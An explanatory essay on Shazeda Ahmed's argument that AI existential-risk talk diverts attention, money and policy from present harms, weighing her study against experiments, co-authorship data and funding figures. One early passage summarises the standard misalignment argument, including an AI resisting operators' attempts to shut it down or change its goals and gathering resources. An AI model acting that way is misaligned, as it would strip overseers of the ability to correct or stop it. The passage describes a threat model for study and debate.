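# Shazeda Ahmed on existential risk and the present harms of AI

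## The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics

Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist of technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that talk of artificial intelligence (AI) ending humanity draws money, policymakers' time and press coverage away from harms AI already causes, such as racial discrimination. Ahmed says much of that talk spreads with help from donors close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good.

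The claim belongs to an older dispute between two loose groups. People in the AI safety community, many of them with ties to EA, work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The label "AI ethics" covers researchers and advocates who work on documented harms such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Neither name is exact. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work. That definition would include most of AI ethics, but it does not fit well with how safety researchers and organisations commonly describe their goal, which is to prevent catastrophe from future systems. A systematic literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found a great deal of safety research on problems with current systems, including work on adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model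 reliable when someone gives it deliberately misleading inputs. Ahmed criticises the safety community, so the criticism need not apply to the whole field of safety research.

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The second part of this definition comes from philosophy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people who argue about AI mostly have extinction in mind. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Simple arithmetic connects the two ideas. If a trillion people could live in the future provided humanity survives, then lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in a million is worth a million lives in expectation, more than almost any hospital or vaccine could save.

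Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks. Ahmed remarked in *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview with UCLA's data programme, DataX, that some people expect AGI to solve every social problem and others call it a pseudoscientific fiction. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue people's actual aims. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she explained that in practice this means identifying people's values, encoding them in a system and testing whether the system follows them under many conditions.

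Misalignment is what the AI safety community fears most, and Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for that fear step by step. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever goal a system ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources will usually help to reach it. A system that can improve its own design might come to exceed human ability quickly. When its operators notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to shut it down or change its goal, it may resist, and by then it may be too capable for anyone to stop. (A second route to catastrophe needs no runaway system, only a person who uses AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.)

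AI ethics typically deals with harms that are much smaller in scale and already happening. On Overthink, Ahmed gave the example of police arresting the wrong person after a face-recognition system mismatches a photograph. She also described hiring software that is trained on the CVs of white men from elite universities and is then used to assess everyone else. The victim of a wrongful arrest can sue, and researchers can measure how often a system errs and for whom. The case for extinction risk has to rest on argument, experiments with present systems and judgments of probability, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Much of the dispute comes from how much weight each group gives to these less direct kinds of evidence.

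### How the quarrel became public

In November 2022 *Wired* published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, an essay by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former Google researcher who now leads the Distributed AI Research Institute. Gebru attacked EA's influence on the AI research agenda and blamed the movement for helping to create a race to build harmful systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, and the dispute, previously one among specialists, soon had a very large audience.

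Two open letters followed in 2023. The first, in March, called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that Elon Musk signed it but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. The second came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* quotes its central sentence, which describes the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

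Many ethicists objected angrily. Sætra, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics*, says a very long list of experts attacked the two texts, including Gebru, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker, Deb Raji and Safiya Noble, who is one of Ahmed's mentors at UCLA. But the two communities were less divided than this list suggests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats broad support for the proposed halt as evidence that both worry about unconstrained AI. It also pairs several of their research topics. For example, ethicists ask for transparency and safety researchers for interpretability, and both want to know what goes on inside an opaque model.

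Swoboda and colleagues have collected the main objections. One of the colleagues works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the March letter. At a human-rights conference in June 2023, Gebru called the extinction story a diversion spread by some of the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. A *Nature* editorial that year argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which benefits the companies by attracting investment and weakening calls for regulation. The editors also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked for attention to known problems, including biased training data and the erosion of privacy. Gebru's objection concerns motive, the editorial's concerns who gets to speak, and only Kaltheuner's is a plain request about priorities,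 so one can accept any of them and doubt the others.

All that is now more than three years old, and critics have since moved in more than one direction. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the effects of automated decisions, published a position paper that concedes much more to the other side. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, and they accept that future people matter. They give three reasons for rejecting AGI as the sole focus of policy.

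Loi and colleagues raise three objections. First, many people in the debate assume AGI is coming and ask only how to align it, not whether to build it or under what constraints. Second, a probability of extinction from AI is a personal judgment collected in a survey, with no repeated trials behind it as there are for a coin toss. Yet in the sort of multiplication shown above, even a 1% chance outweighs any harm that falls only on people alive today. Third, they think such calculations look neutral but favour harms that are easy to count, such as extinction, over those that are not, such as violations of dignity. They conclude that safety research and work on accountability could in principle inform each other, but that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as one side's method is designed to override the other's concerns.

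The objection about numbers is the best of the three, but it also applies to Loi and colleagues' own argument. They propose that human rights violations could wear down democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against any grave threat, and they call this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. That is also a judgment of probability without a record of past cases, and they admit that developing the point would take empirical research. Their conclusion about dialogue seems too strong as well. It holds against someone whose concern about AI rests on the trillions who might live later, but it has much less force against someone who expects dangerous systems soon, because the people at risk are already alive and no sum over future generations is necessary. Ahmed mentioned on Overthink that some in the community expect either disaster or utopia within three to five years.

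In practice AlgorithmWatch wants tools for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, tests of how language models handle elections, and journalism about data centres and the workers who train AI. People can support all of this without thinking existential risk is nonsense.

Blunter versions of the complaint are still common. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote in September that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained in November of doomsday hype "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats. Lennard, a columnist for a left-wing news site, and Mollick are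 unlikely allies. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two camps. Ahmed, too, told Overthink that treating ethics and safety as opposites had never made sense, and she does not claim the label "AI ethics".

### How Ahmed came to study AI safety

Ahmed came to the subject from China studies. A biography from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) lists a doctorate from Berkeley's School of Information and a Fulbright fellowship at Peking University's law school, where Ahmed did fieldwork on how technology firms and the Chinese government work together on the country's social credit system. The system Ahmed described to UCLA DataX is closer to a court sanction than to the morality score for every citizen that many people in the United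 States believed it was. If someone breaks an administrative rule, for instance by not paying taxes, and then fails to appear in court, a judge can blacklist that person. Airlines, high-speed rail operators and technology companies receive the list and restrict what the person can do. City governments worried about exceeding their authority by punishing people twice, and were wary of company data they could not verify.

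Ahmed's work on AI safety grew out of a second story about China. In the same interview, Ahmed said that people in Silicon Valley and the US government have talked for about a decade of an "AI arms race" whose winner will supply most of the world's AI and shape its values. Ahmed traces an earlier version to the 1980s, when Japan planned an AI programme to support an ageing population and a shrinking workforce. With little evidence, people in the US military and at Stanford presented the programme as a bid for military domination, and the alarm helped to raise money for the Pentagon's research agency. In the recent version, the prize gradually changed from AI to AGI. Ahmed wanted to know who had been promoting that idea, and why it attracted so much more money than work on everyday harms. The podcast Computer Says Maybe similarly describes Ahmed's view that the field of AI safety has deep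 roots in American fear that China will build AGI first.

In 2022, EA and longtermist projects received a sudden influx of money from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, through the Future Fund, a grant-making body connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ahmed had known people from these circles since graduate school, as a close-knit group at the edge of academic and industry events. In a conversation with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled expecting that so much capital would give a well-placed community a boost. Some of the grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching, and some recipients thought of the money as just another grant and did not ask about the ideas behind it.

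FTX went bankrupt before the end of the year and the Future Fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked the co-authors, all colleagues at Princeton, why the research would still matter if the community were gone by 2023. They answered that it would at least show how a cycle of AI hype works. Instead, the community grew. The resulting paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), studies how its members form and spread their ideas. By then Ahmed had moved to UCLA, first to its Center on Race and Digital Justice and later to the DataX programme.

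### Four things that existential risk could crowd out

The recurring complaint is that existential risk takes up attention or resources that would otherwise go to present harms. *Mind the Gap!* names these resources as talent, funding and attention. Attention includes both lawmakers' time and press coverage, which are scarce in different ways. Evidence about one of these four resources may reveal little about the others.

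Funding is the easiest to count and perhaps the easiest to misread. Even if donors give ten times as much to AI safety as to work on bias, safety is crowding out that work only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to it. Effective altruist donors may have given to something else entirely. A host of Overthink recalled that effective altruists used to recommend paying for deworming medicine in Kenya and that some of them now recommend AI. If the money moved from deworming to AI, the loss would fall on Kenyan children, which is a serious concern but a different one from Ahmed's.

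AI safety and AI ethics may compete for policymakers' time, because a legislature has only so many days and staff. Ahmed told Hendrix that when officials invite people in to discuss speculative risks, they lose time for problems whose solutions they could test. Loi and colleagues describe how a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that the fellowship provided access to a policymaker, but finding out whether Heinrich's office then neglected some other AI problem would require examining what the senators discussed and proposed.

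The third is media and public attention, which is what Mollick and Lennard have in mind. A front page has a fixed size, but the total coverage of AI does not. A frightening story about extinction could bring in readers who then learn about face recognition, or it could use up their patience. Researchers can test which happens by showing people one kind of story and measuring their concern about the other kind of harm.

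Critics mention the trade-off in researchers' careers less often. The *Field building* study opens with an imagined computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology, joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading about their safety in the evenings. A person can do only one full-time job, so the trade-off is strict for each individual. It is less strict for the field as a whole, because the same student might have gone into AI ethics or, without the campus group, might have taken an ordinary software job and worked on neither problem.

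## What Ahmed has argued in the study, in interviews and in the press

Ahmed's published research describes how the AI safety community gains influence. Her complaint that this influence harms other people comes mostly from her interviews. Readers can easily confuse the two and give a podcast remark the authority of a journal article.

### The study in *First Monday*

Ahmed wrote the study with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. It came out on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the open-access online journal First Monday. The researchers asked how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself through its "social, intellectual, and organizational practices". They treat it as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and study its epistemic culture, the practices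 by which such a group makes, checks and spreads its claims. Both terms are neutral. Particle physicists also have an epistemic culture, with settled views on what counts as a detection and who has to check it.

The team looked at four kinds of activity. Web forums and career advice bring people in and point them towards jobs. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of AGI. Research papers set out technical problems, and prize competitions reward people for working on them. The study's main claim, as described in the notice for Ahmed's talk on the work in progress at Princeton CITP, is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that members who take jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations then carry the community's ideas into the wider debate.

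Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped develop a class there on human extinction, makes a similar observation in a July 2023 *Washington Post* article, which the *Anchorage Daily News* reprinted. He describes the forums as a form of peer review, since writers revise their posts in response to comments, but one that leaves out the academic world.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research standards for the field, calls the study an ethnography, a close observation of how a group lives and works. According to the paper, the study found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with much influence over policy. The paper also draws on the study's worry about monoculture, in which everyone comes to reason the same way. The study sets no standards for good research, a gap the proposed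 code would fill by requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Someone who thinks existential risk is the world's most important problem could support that requirement as easily as Ahmed could.

Ahmed and the co-authors describe one community in detail and say that they will not examine AI ethics in depth. That limit is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves the findings without a comparison. Tight networks and a shared reading list may be specific to AI safety, or they may be normal in any young field, including AI ethics.

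The special issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative or too general about people, and he attributed this to pressure within computing not to criticise the community. He may well be right, but having like-minded writers review each other because mainstream reviewers have been unreceptive is close to what critics dislike about the AI safety forums.

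### How the argument grew

The *Post* reporter paraphrases Ahmed only once, as saying that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures for swapping ideas. Gebru and other ethicists make the charge in the same article that AI safety draws attention away from racist mortgage algorithms. Ahmed later said that her team's research had partly inspired the *Post*'s reporting on campus AI safety groups, so the article is not fully independent support for the study.

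Ahmed made a much larger argument on Overthink on 9 April 2024, and again to Hendrix in May. It started with money from donors close to effective altruism, which she said had paid for non-profits, think tanks and even polling organisations that produce figures on how many people believe AI will kill everyone and pass them to journalists and officials. She said donors had also sent money through older institutions such as the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of basic research, while students had begun asking for courses on alignment.

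Ahmed thinks the AI safety community's quick success shows how vulnerable universities and companies were to hype. In her view, the community is using think tanks and polls exactly as their designers intended, not corrupting institutions that otherwise work well. She borrows the phrase "computing as synecdoche" from research on the social uses of computing. A synecdoche is a part that stands for the whole, and the phrase means that a computer system can reveal what is wrong with the institution around it. Her example is *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's book about algorithms that help decide who gets welfare or housing. If she is right, the donors are only part of the problem, because another rich group could do the same for another cause.

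Ahmed argues that people in the community post research without formal review and build quickly on one another's work because they think time is short. Career advice adds to the pressure. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, judges causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed recalls it describing AI safety as neglected while everybody worked on ethics, and she told Overthink that funding has since reversed this. By the community's own formula, each additional recruit should now count for less, although a problem that is no longer neglected can still be important enough to come first.

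Ahmed described the result to Hendrix as "manufactured urgency". The phrase could mean that people fake their alarm, or that a community produces sincere alarm by constantly repeating and rewarding it. The second reading fits her other remarks much better. The title of her Computer Says Maybe episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, also supports that reading, though the wording is the programme's.

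Ahmed's main example from policymaking is the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence. She said the order treated dangerous uses of AI like the acquisition of weapons, and that this took a lot of energy away from more practical ways of regulating AI in everyday life. She said people had wanted rules on hate speech and copyright for years, but did not name a bill or provision that officials dropped. Hendrix said that at a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer went round the room asking everyone to estimate the probability of doom. This fits Ahmed's account, but one question at one meeting is not much evidence about a legislature's priorities.

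Meanwhile, officials put off work on the problems they could solve. Ahmed thinks the delay also means the United States loses its chance to be a "norm entrepreneur", a country whose rules others copy.

In an undated interview with UCLA DataX, online by June 2026, Ahmed extends the argument to the media. She says that philanthropic money places journalists in major newsrooms, and that some arrive with AI safety views already in mind, which raises the worry that they are "laundering that ideology". She adds that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety, and that a newcomer might take their views for the consensus. Ahmed says Jaźwińska increasingly regards this as a distortion. But *TIME* set out to list influential people, so a fifth could be a fair estimate of the field's influence and still be a poor guide to what most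 researchers believe.

Metcalf, who sides with Ahmed, told Hendrix that most work on AI is already practical and aimed at modest improvements in people's lives, but lacks the money, attention and coherence of the rival vision. This complicates Ahmed's argument. If Metcalf is right, concern about existential risk has not displaced practical work in laboratories, though it may have displaced it in newspapers or in the budgets of a few large foundations.

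### Biological weapons and the cost of being wrong

Ahmed used the example of biological weapons in both 2024 interviews. People in AI safety fear that someone will use AI to build one, and they have pressed governments to act. She replies that instructions for making such weapons have been online for as long as the internet has existed, a point she credits to Noble and to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. An attacker would still need a laboratory and reagents, and would have to do the work. Rules about AI might therefore change nothing, and if no attack came, governments would have spent time and money preventing something that might never have happened anyway.

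The first part of Ahmed's argument works if a would-be attacker's main obstacle is getting hold of a laboratory, since a chatbot that repeats public instructions would then make little difference. If the obstacle is skill, such as working out why a culture keeps dying, a chatbot that can answer question after question could help more than a document. Ahmed's argument doesn't settle this second case.

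The last step is weaker. When a government guards against an attack and none comes, either there was no danger or the precautions worked, and the absence of an attack is not enough to show which. An airline that has never had a hijacking cannot conclude that it should stop screening passengers. A better objection is that the resources would have done more good elsewhere, but that argument requires an estimate of the risk, and critics of AI safety distrust such estimates.

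Ahmed does better when she asks what society stands to lose if the warnings are wrong. She wants journalists with access to the field's leading figures to ask them this in public, because those figures never have to discuss the money, time and careers that may have been wasted. It is fair to ask this of anyone who spends large sums on a forecast, but Ahmed spends much less time on the equally fair question of what happens if the sceptics are wrong.

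She also cites Deb Raji's "fallacy of functionality", the habit of assuming that an AI system does what its makers advertise. Ahmed reports Gebru's view that even people who want to halt AI add to the hype by insisting on how powerful it is. Systems have become far more capable since April 2024, so this argument is now a weaker reply to worries about powerful AI in general, but it is still a good reason to test a particular product before a police force or an employer buys it.

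### Disclosure of funding

Ahmed's most practical proposal came from a question Molly Crockett asked when Ahmed first presented the study at Princeton. Crockett wanted to know whether AI safety had a culture of disclosure like the one for research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen the opposite on the forums, where people advised one another to leave out or play down a project's connection to effective altruism.

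The *Post* article describes a milder case. An organiser of Stanford's student alignment group advertised a seminar to the university's mailing lists. He said openly that human extinction was at stake but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism, so students could not see which movement was behind the seminar. In an earlier blog post he had written of "reputational hazards" and a plan to avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned" AI professors.

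Ahmed expects fuller disclosure to show how some voices are "crowding out others". It would show who pays whom, but a list of grants cannot show which other reports went unwritten. Disclosure is worth having even if it doesn't prove crowding out, because readers of a think-tank report or a newspaper article ought to know who pays whom.

### Race, eugenics and the TESCREAL thesis

Ahmed's standard examples of present harm are biased hiring software and wrongful arrests. She also told Overthink that the building of the AI safety field in some ways resembles the promotion of race science, whose supporters had to create journals and venues to make it look legitimate because so many others contested it.

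The parallel concerns how a field wins recognition and does not accuse its members of racism. It is still the weakest of her arguments. Founders of new fields nearly always create journals and venues, whether or not the field turns out to be sound. Burrell and Metcalf, for example, put together their special issue because papers on power in AI had trouble getting published. The comparison leaves a strong impression of guilt, but it cannot help anyone decide whether AI safety is good science.

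Ahmed attributed to Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres the harsher charge that AGI is itself a eugenicist project. She herself said that eugenicist arguments are easy to find in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which includes thought experiments about selecting for traits in human reproduction. She also called the field's work "techno-ableist", meaning that it treats technology as a way to move everyone towards an ideal, able body and leaves no place for disability.

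Gebru and Torres set out their case in another paper in the special issue. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (here, an online subculture devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of most of them hope that technology will remake human beings or carry their descendants into space. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the reason the leading AI companies exist. Two of DeepMind's founders, for instance, had long been part of these circles before Google bought the company in hope of profit.

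The thesis also gives "existential risk" a less familiar meaning. If an existential catastrophe is anything that prevents a post-human utopia, people could avoid one and still let *Homo sapiens* disappear. Torres concludes that success on those terms would be a disaster for most of humanity. That is a serious objection to one vision of the future, but it does not apply to someone who simply does not want AI to kill the people now alive. Gebru and Torres accept that many employees of AI companies reject the vision or do not know how close they are to it.

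Ahmed uses the acronym as shorthand for the circles she met as a graduate student, and told Hendrix that such names are necessary because the groups do not disclose their links. Her study instead uses the term "AI safety epistemic community" and describes that community through its forums, forecasts, papers and prizes. This description does not depend on the claim that seven ideologies explain the AI industry.

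### What Ahmed grants to the other side

Ahmed is less hostile to the people she studies than her harsher remarks suggest. She told Overthink that most of the people she has interviewed are "very earnest", and that some neither identify as effective altruists nor believe in longtermism. Many seem to want a place to talk about these questions without stigma. She has met people who wear effective altruist merchandise but say they only like the community.

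This is in slight tension with another idea Ahmed recommends. Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student in Europe, distinguishes a public effective altruism, with causes such as animal welfare, from a core that includes the fear of AI and some transhumanist beliefs. Ahmed summarizes the public side as a Trojan horse for the core. But she also asks how many recruits know about the distinction, and treats that as an open question.

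Ahmed agreed with a friend, who moves between believers and sceptics, that things could "get really weird really soon" and that some of the community's work was worth keeping. She gave the example of watermarking, which marks text so that a reader can tell a machine wrote it, though she was unsure whether anyone had made it work. She dislikes how such ordinary fixes are presented as engineers heroically saving the future. She also thinks the community assumes companies will keep spreading AI everywhere, and so seldom asks where people could do without it.

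She refuses to set ethics against safety for a similar reason. She said that many people who study AI's effects on work and politics, including her, do not call their subject "AI ethics". She also repeated a criticism of her own allies that she had heard from some civil society advocates. They told her that AI safety has a monopoly on the future because it sold utopia so well, while those who warn about present harms have not described a future that anyone would want to live in. According to the hosts, she said after the recording that above all she wanted listeners to come away calm.

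### What a study of one community can detect

Ethnography is a good way to find out how influence works. A researcher who follows the forums and the career advice can see how a student joins a club, learns its vocabulary, and later takes a job in a company or a government office. A survey would miss much of this. Ahmed and the co-authors looked in the right places for learning whether AI safety has built an effective way to spread its ideas.

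But all four of those places are inside the community. If a civil rights group lost a grant, or a senator's aide cancelled a meeting about face recognition, there would be no record of it on an AI safety forum. To find such losses, someone would have to follow the same donors, officials and newspapers over time and compare what they did before and after existential risk became prominent. Even then, a change could have other causes, since ChatGPT arrived in the same months and also changed what people wrote and legislated about AI.

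## What experiments and counts show about attention, money and policy

People arguing about crowding out often confuse the share of attention that goes to present harms with the amount. Suppose people give AI 100 units of attention one year, 90 of them to present harms, and 300 units a few years later, 150 of them to present harms. The share has fallen from 90% to 50%, so someone who works on biased hiring software may well feel pushed aside, but the amount has risen by two-thirds.

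Neither number shows whether existential risk took anything away from present harms, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If present harms would otherwise have reached 200 units, they lost 50 even though their total grew. If talk of extinction drew people to the subject, present harms might have stayed at 90 without it.

### What alarming headlines do to other worries

Researchers can test the effects of talk of extinction by showing alarming stories to some people and not to others, though this can't reveal how the past few years would have gone without such talk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about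 AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. It rose by 0.18 points in the first study, and in the third the rise was small enough to be due to chance. Respondents also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

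One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Once they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. They ran the third and largest study partly to check the earlier results, and found no drop. The earlier drop was probably noise, though trying to reproduce it would be a good first step for anyone who wants to defend the distraction claim.

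The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that a frightening story makes readers worry less about other things. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since participants saw only five headlines and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A bigger limit is that rating scales do not force anyone to choose. A participant can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a foundation with one grant left cannot fund two applicants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of what goes wrong when people treat AI systems as human, also concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a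 "visibility gap" around documented harms, a claim about institutions that no survey of the public could refute.

Some campaigners on the safety side have reached similar conclusions about the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, while concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), Seismic found that people rank existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, so it seems unlikely to have displaced many of their other concerns.

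### Two groups of researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how far apart the two fields are by looking at what researchers work on and with whom. It appeared in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The research team started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, and used a language model to remove papers that did not belong. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, 2,874 matched only safety terms and 609 matched both.

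They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together. About 83% of the links joined people in the same field. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. (The overall figure is higher than either because a collaboration between the fields counts against both groups but only once in the total.) Five steps from co-author to co-author were enough to connect 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the gap between the fields is real but not enormous.

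A more dramatic finding, that the link between the fields depends on very few people, is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people writing many papers with many colleagues. How one classifies people also matters. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, which does not look much like two separate camps.

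The fact that two research groups rarely work together doesn't show that one is taking money from the other. Heart specialists and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, for example, yet funding for both can grow. Teams that work side by side may also compete for the same grant.

The paper counts give little sign that ethics research is vanishing. The two fields published almost equal numbers of papers over the six years, and their combined output rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Ethics' share of that output could still have fallen in the later years. The near tie also probably overstates ethics' share of all research, because conference proceedings leave out the web forums and company reports where safety researchers publish a good deal of their work. Detecting displacement would require following individual researchers to see how many stopped publishing on bias when safety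 money arrived. Some researchers with mixed records may have made that switch, but *Mind the Gap!* does not separate them from people who moved the other way or always did both.

### Who pays for what

Ahmed was right to tell Overthink in 2024 that AI safety was no longer neglected, and funding has grown a great deal since. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed as much as in all of 2025.

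Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people looking for grants, lists thirteen funders. Its figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because one fund gives to another.

The closest comparison for work on present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the plan in 2025. The money is for democracy, education, culture, work and security, and averages $100 million a year over five years. The first grants, in May 2026, totaled a little over $18 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, a research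 group where Ahmed once held a position.

On these figures, the safety funders expected to give about eighteen times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI plans to give in an average year. The true ratio between the fields must be smaller, since Humanity AI is only one coalition and governments and universities also pay for research on bias and labour. But to close the gap in philanthropy, other donors would have to give around $1.75 billion a year to work on present harms. Ahmed's claim about the relative size of the two budgets therefore looks sound, although the categories overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to reduce existential risk, had a "fairness" track worth $8 million in its 2026 round, and the Future of Life Institute gave nearly $2 million in 2025 to IASEAI, whose purpose is to bring safety and ethics together.

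It is much less clear that the larger budget came at the expense of the smaller one, because the money comes from different donors. Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and there is no obvious reason to think they would otherwise have paid for work on algorithmic discrimination. Ford and MacArthur promised new money in the same year that Coefficient doubled its spending on AI safety. This resembles the invented example, in which the share fell while the amount rose. Although money has shifted from global health to AI, some also goes the other way. Manifund reports that by default Coefficient now donates its shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

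Money could still draw people away from AI ethics. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to someone who leaves their current work for a full-time job in AI safety or biosecurity. AI ethics would lose people if the recipients came from groups that audit hiring software, but not if they came from advertising technology. The budgets of the two fields would not show that loss. A survey asking recipients what they did before, and what they would have done without the grant, would give better evidence about crowding out than another comparison of total budgets.

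### Donors and the news

Ahmed's complaint about journalists has some factual basis. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports for Semafor that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has placed early-career reporters at NBC News, Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. Its backers include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. The arrangement became controversial after a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits critical of it. OpenAI complained about the reporter's funding, and NBC added a note to the article because the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story.

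Tarbell says that it never directs coverage, and people at several of the newsrooms told Tani that their own editors are in charge. But a donor can influence the news just by choosing whom to pay. The fellows' articles are a better defense. The article that started the dispute was about a company's treatment of its critics, which is clearly a present harm. Fellows are also extra reporters whom the newsrooms did not have to pay for, so their stories need not replace anyone else's. A fair test would compare these newsrooms' coverage of bias or surveillance with that of similar newsrooms without fellows.

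Ahmed's remark that about a fifth of *TIME*'s recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety remains unconfirmed. Checking it against TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) or a later edition would require deciding, for instance, whether the head of an AI company who warns of extinction belongs to the safety community. A list of 100 does have a fixed number of places, so each person included keeps someone else out, but that person might be another executive rather than a civil rights researcher.

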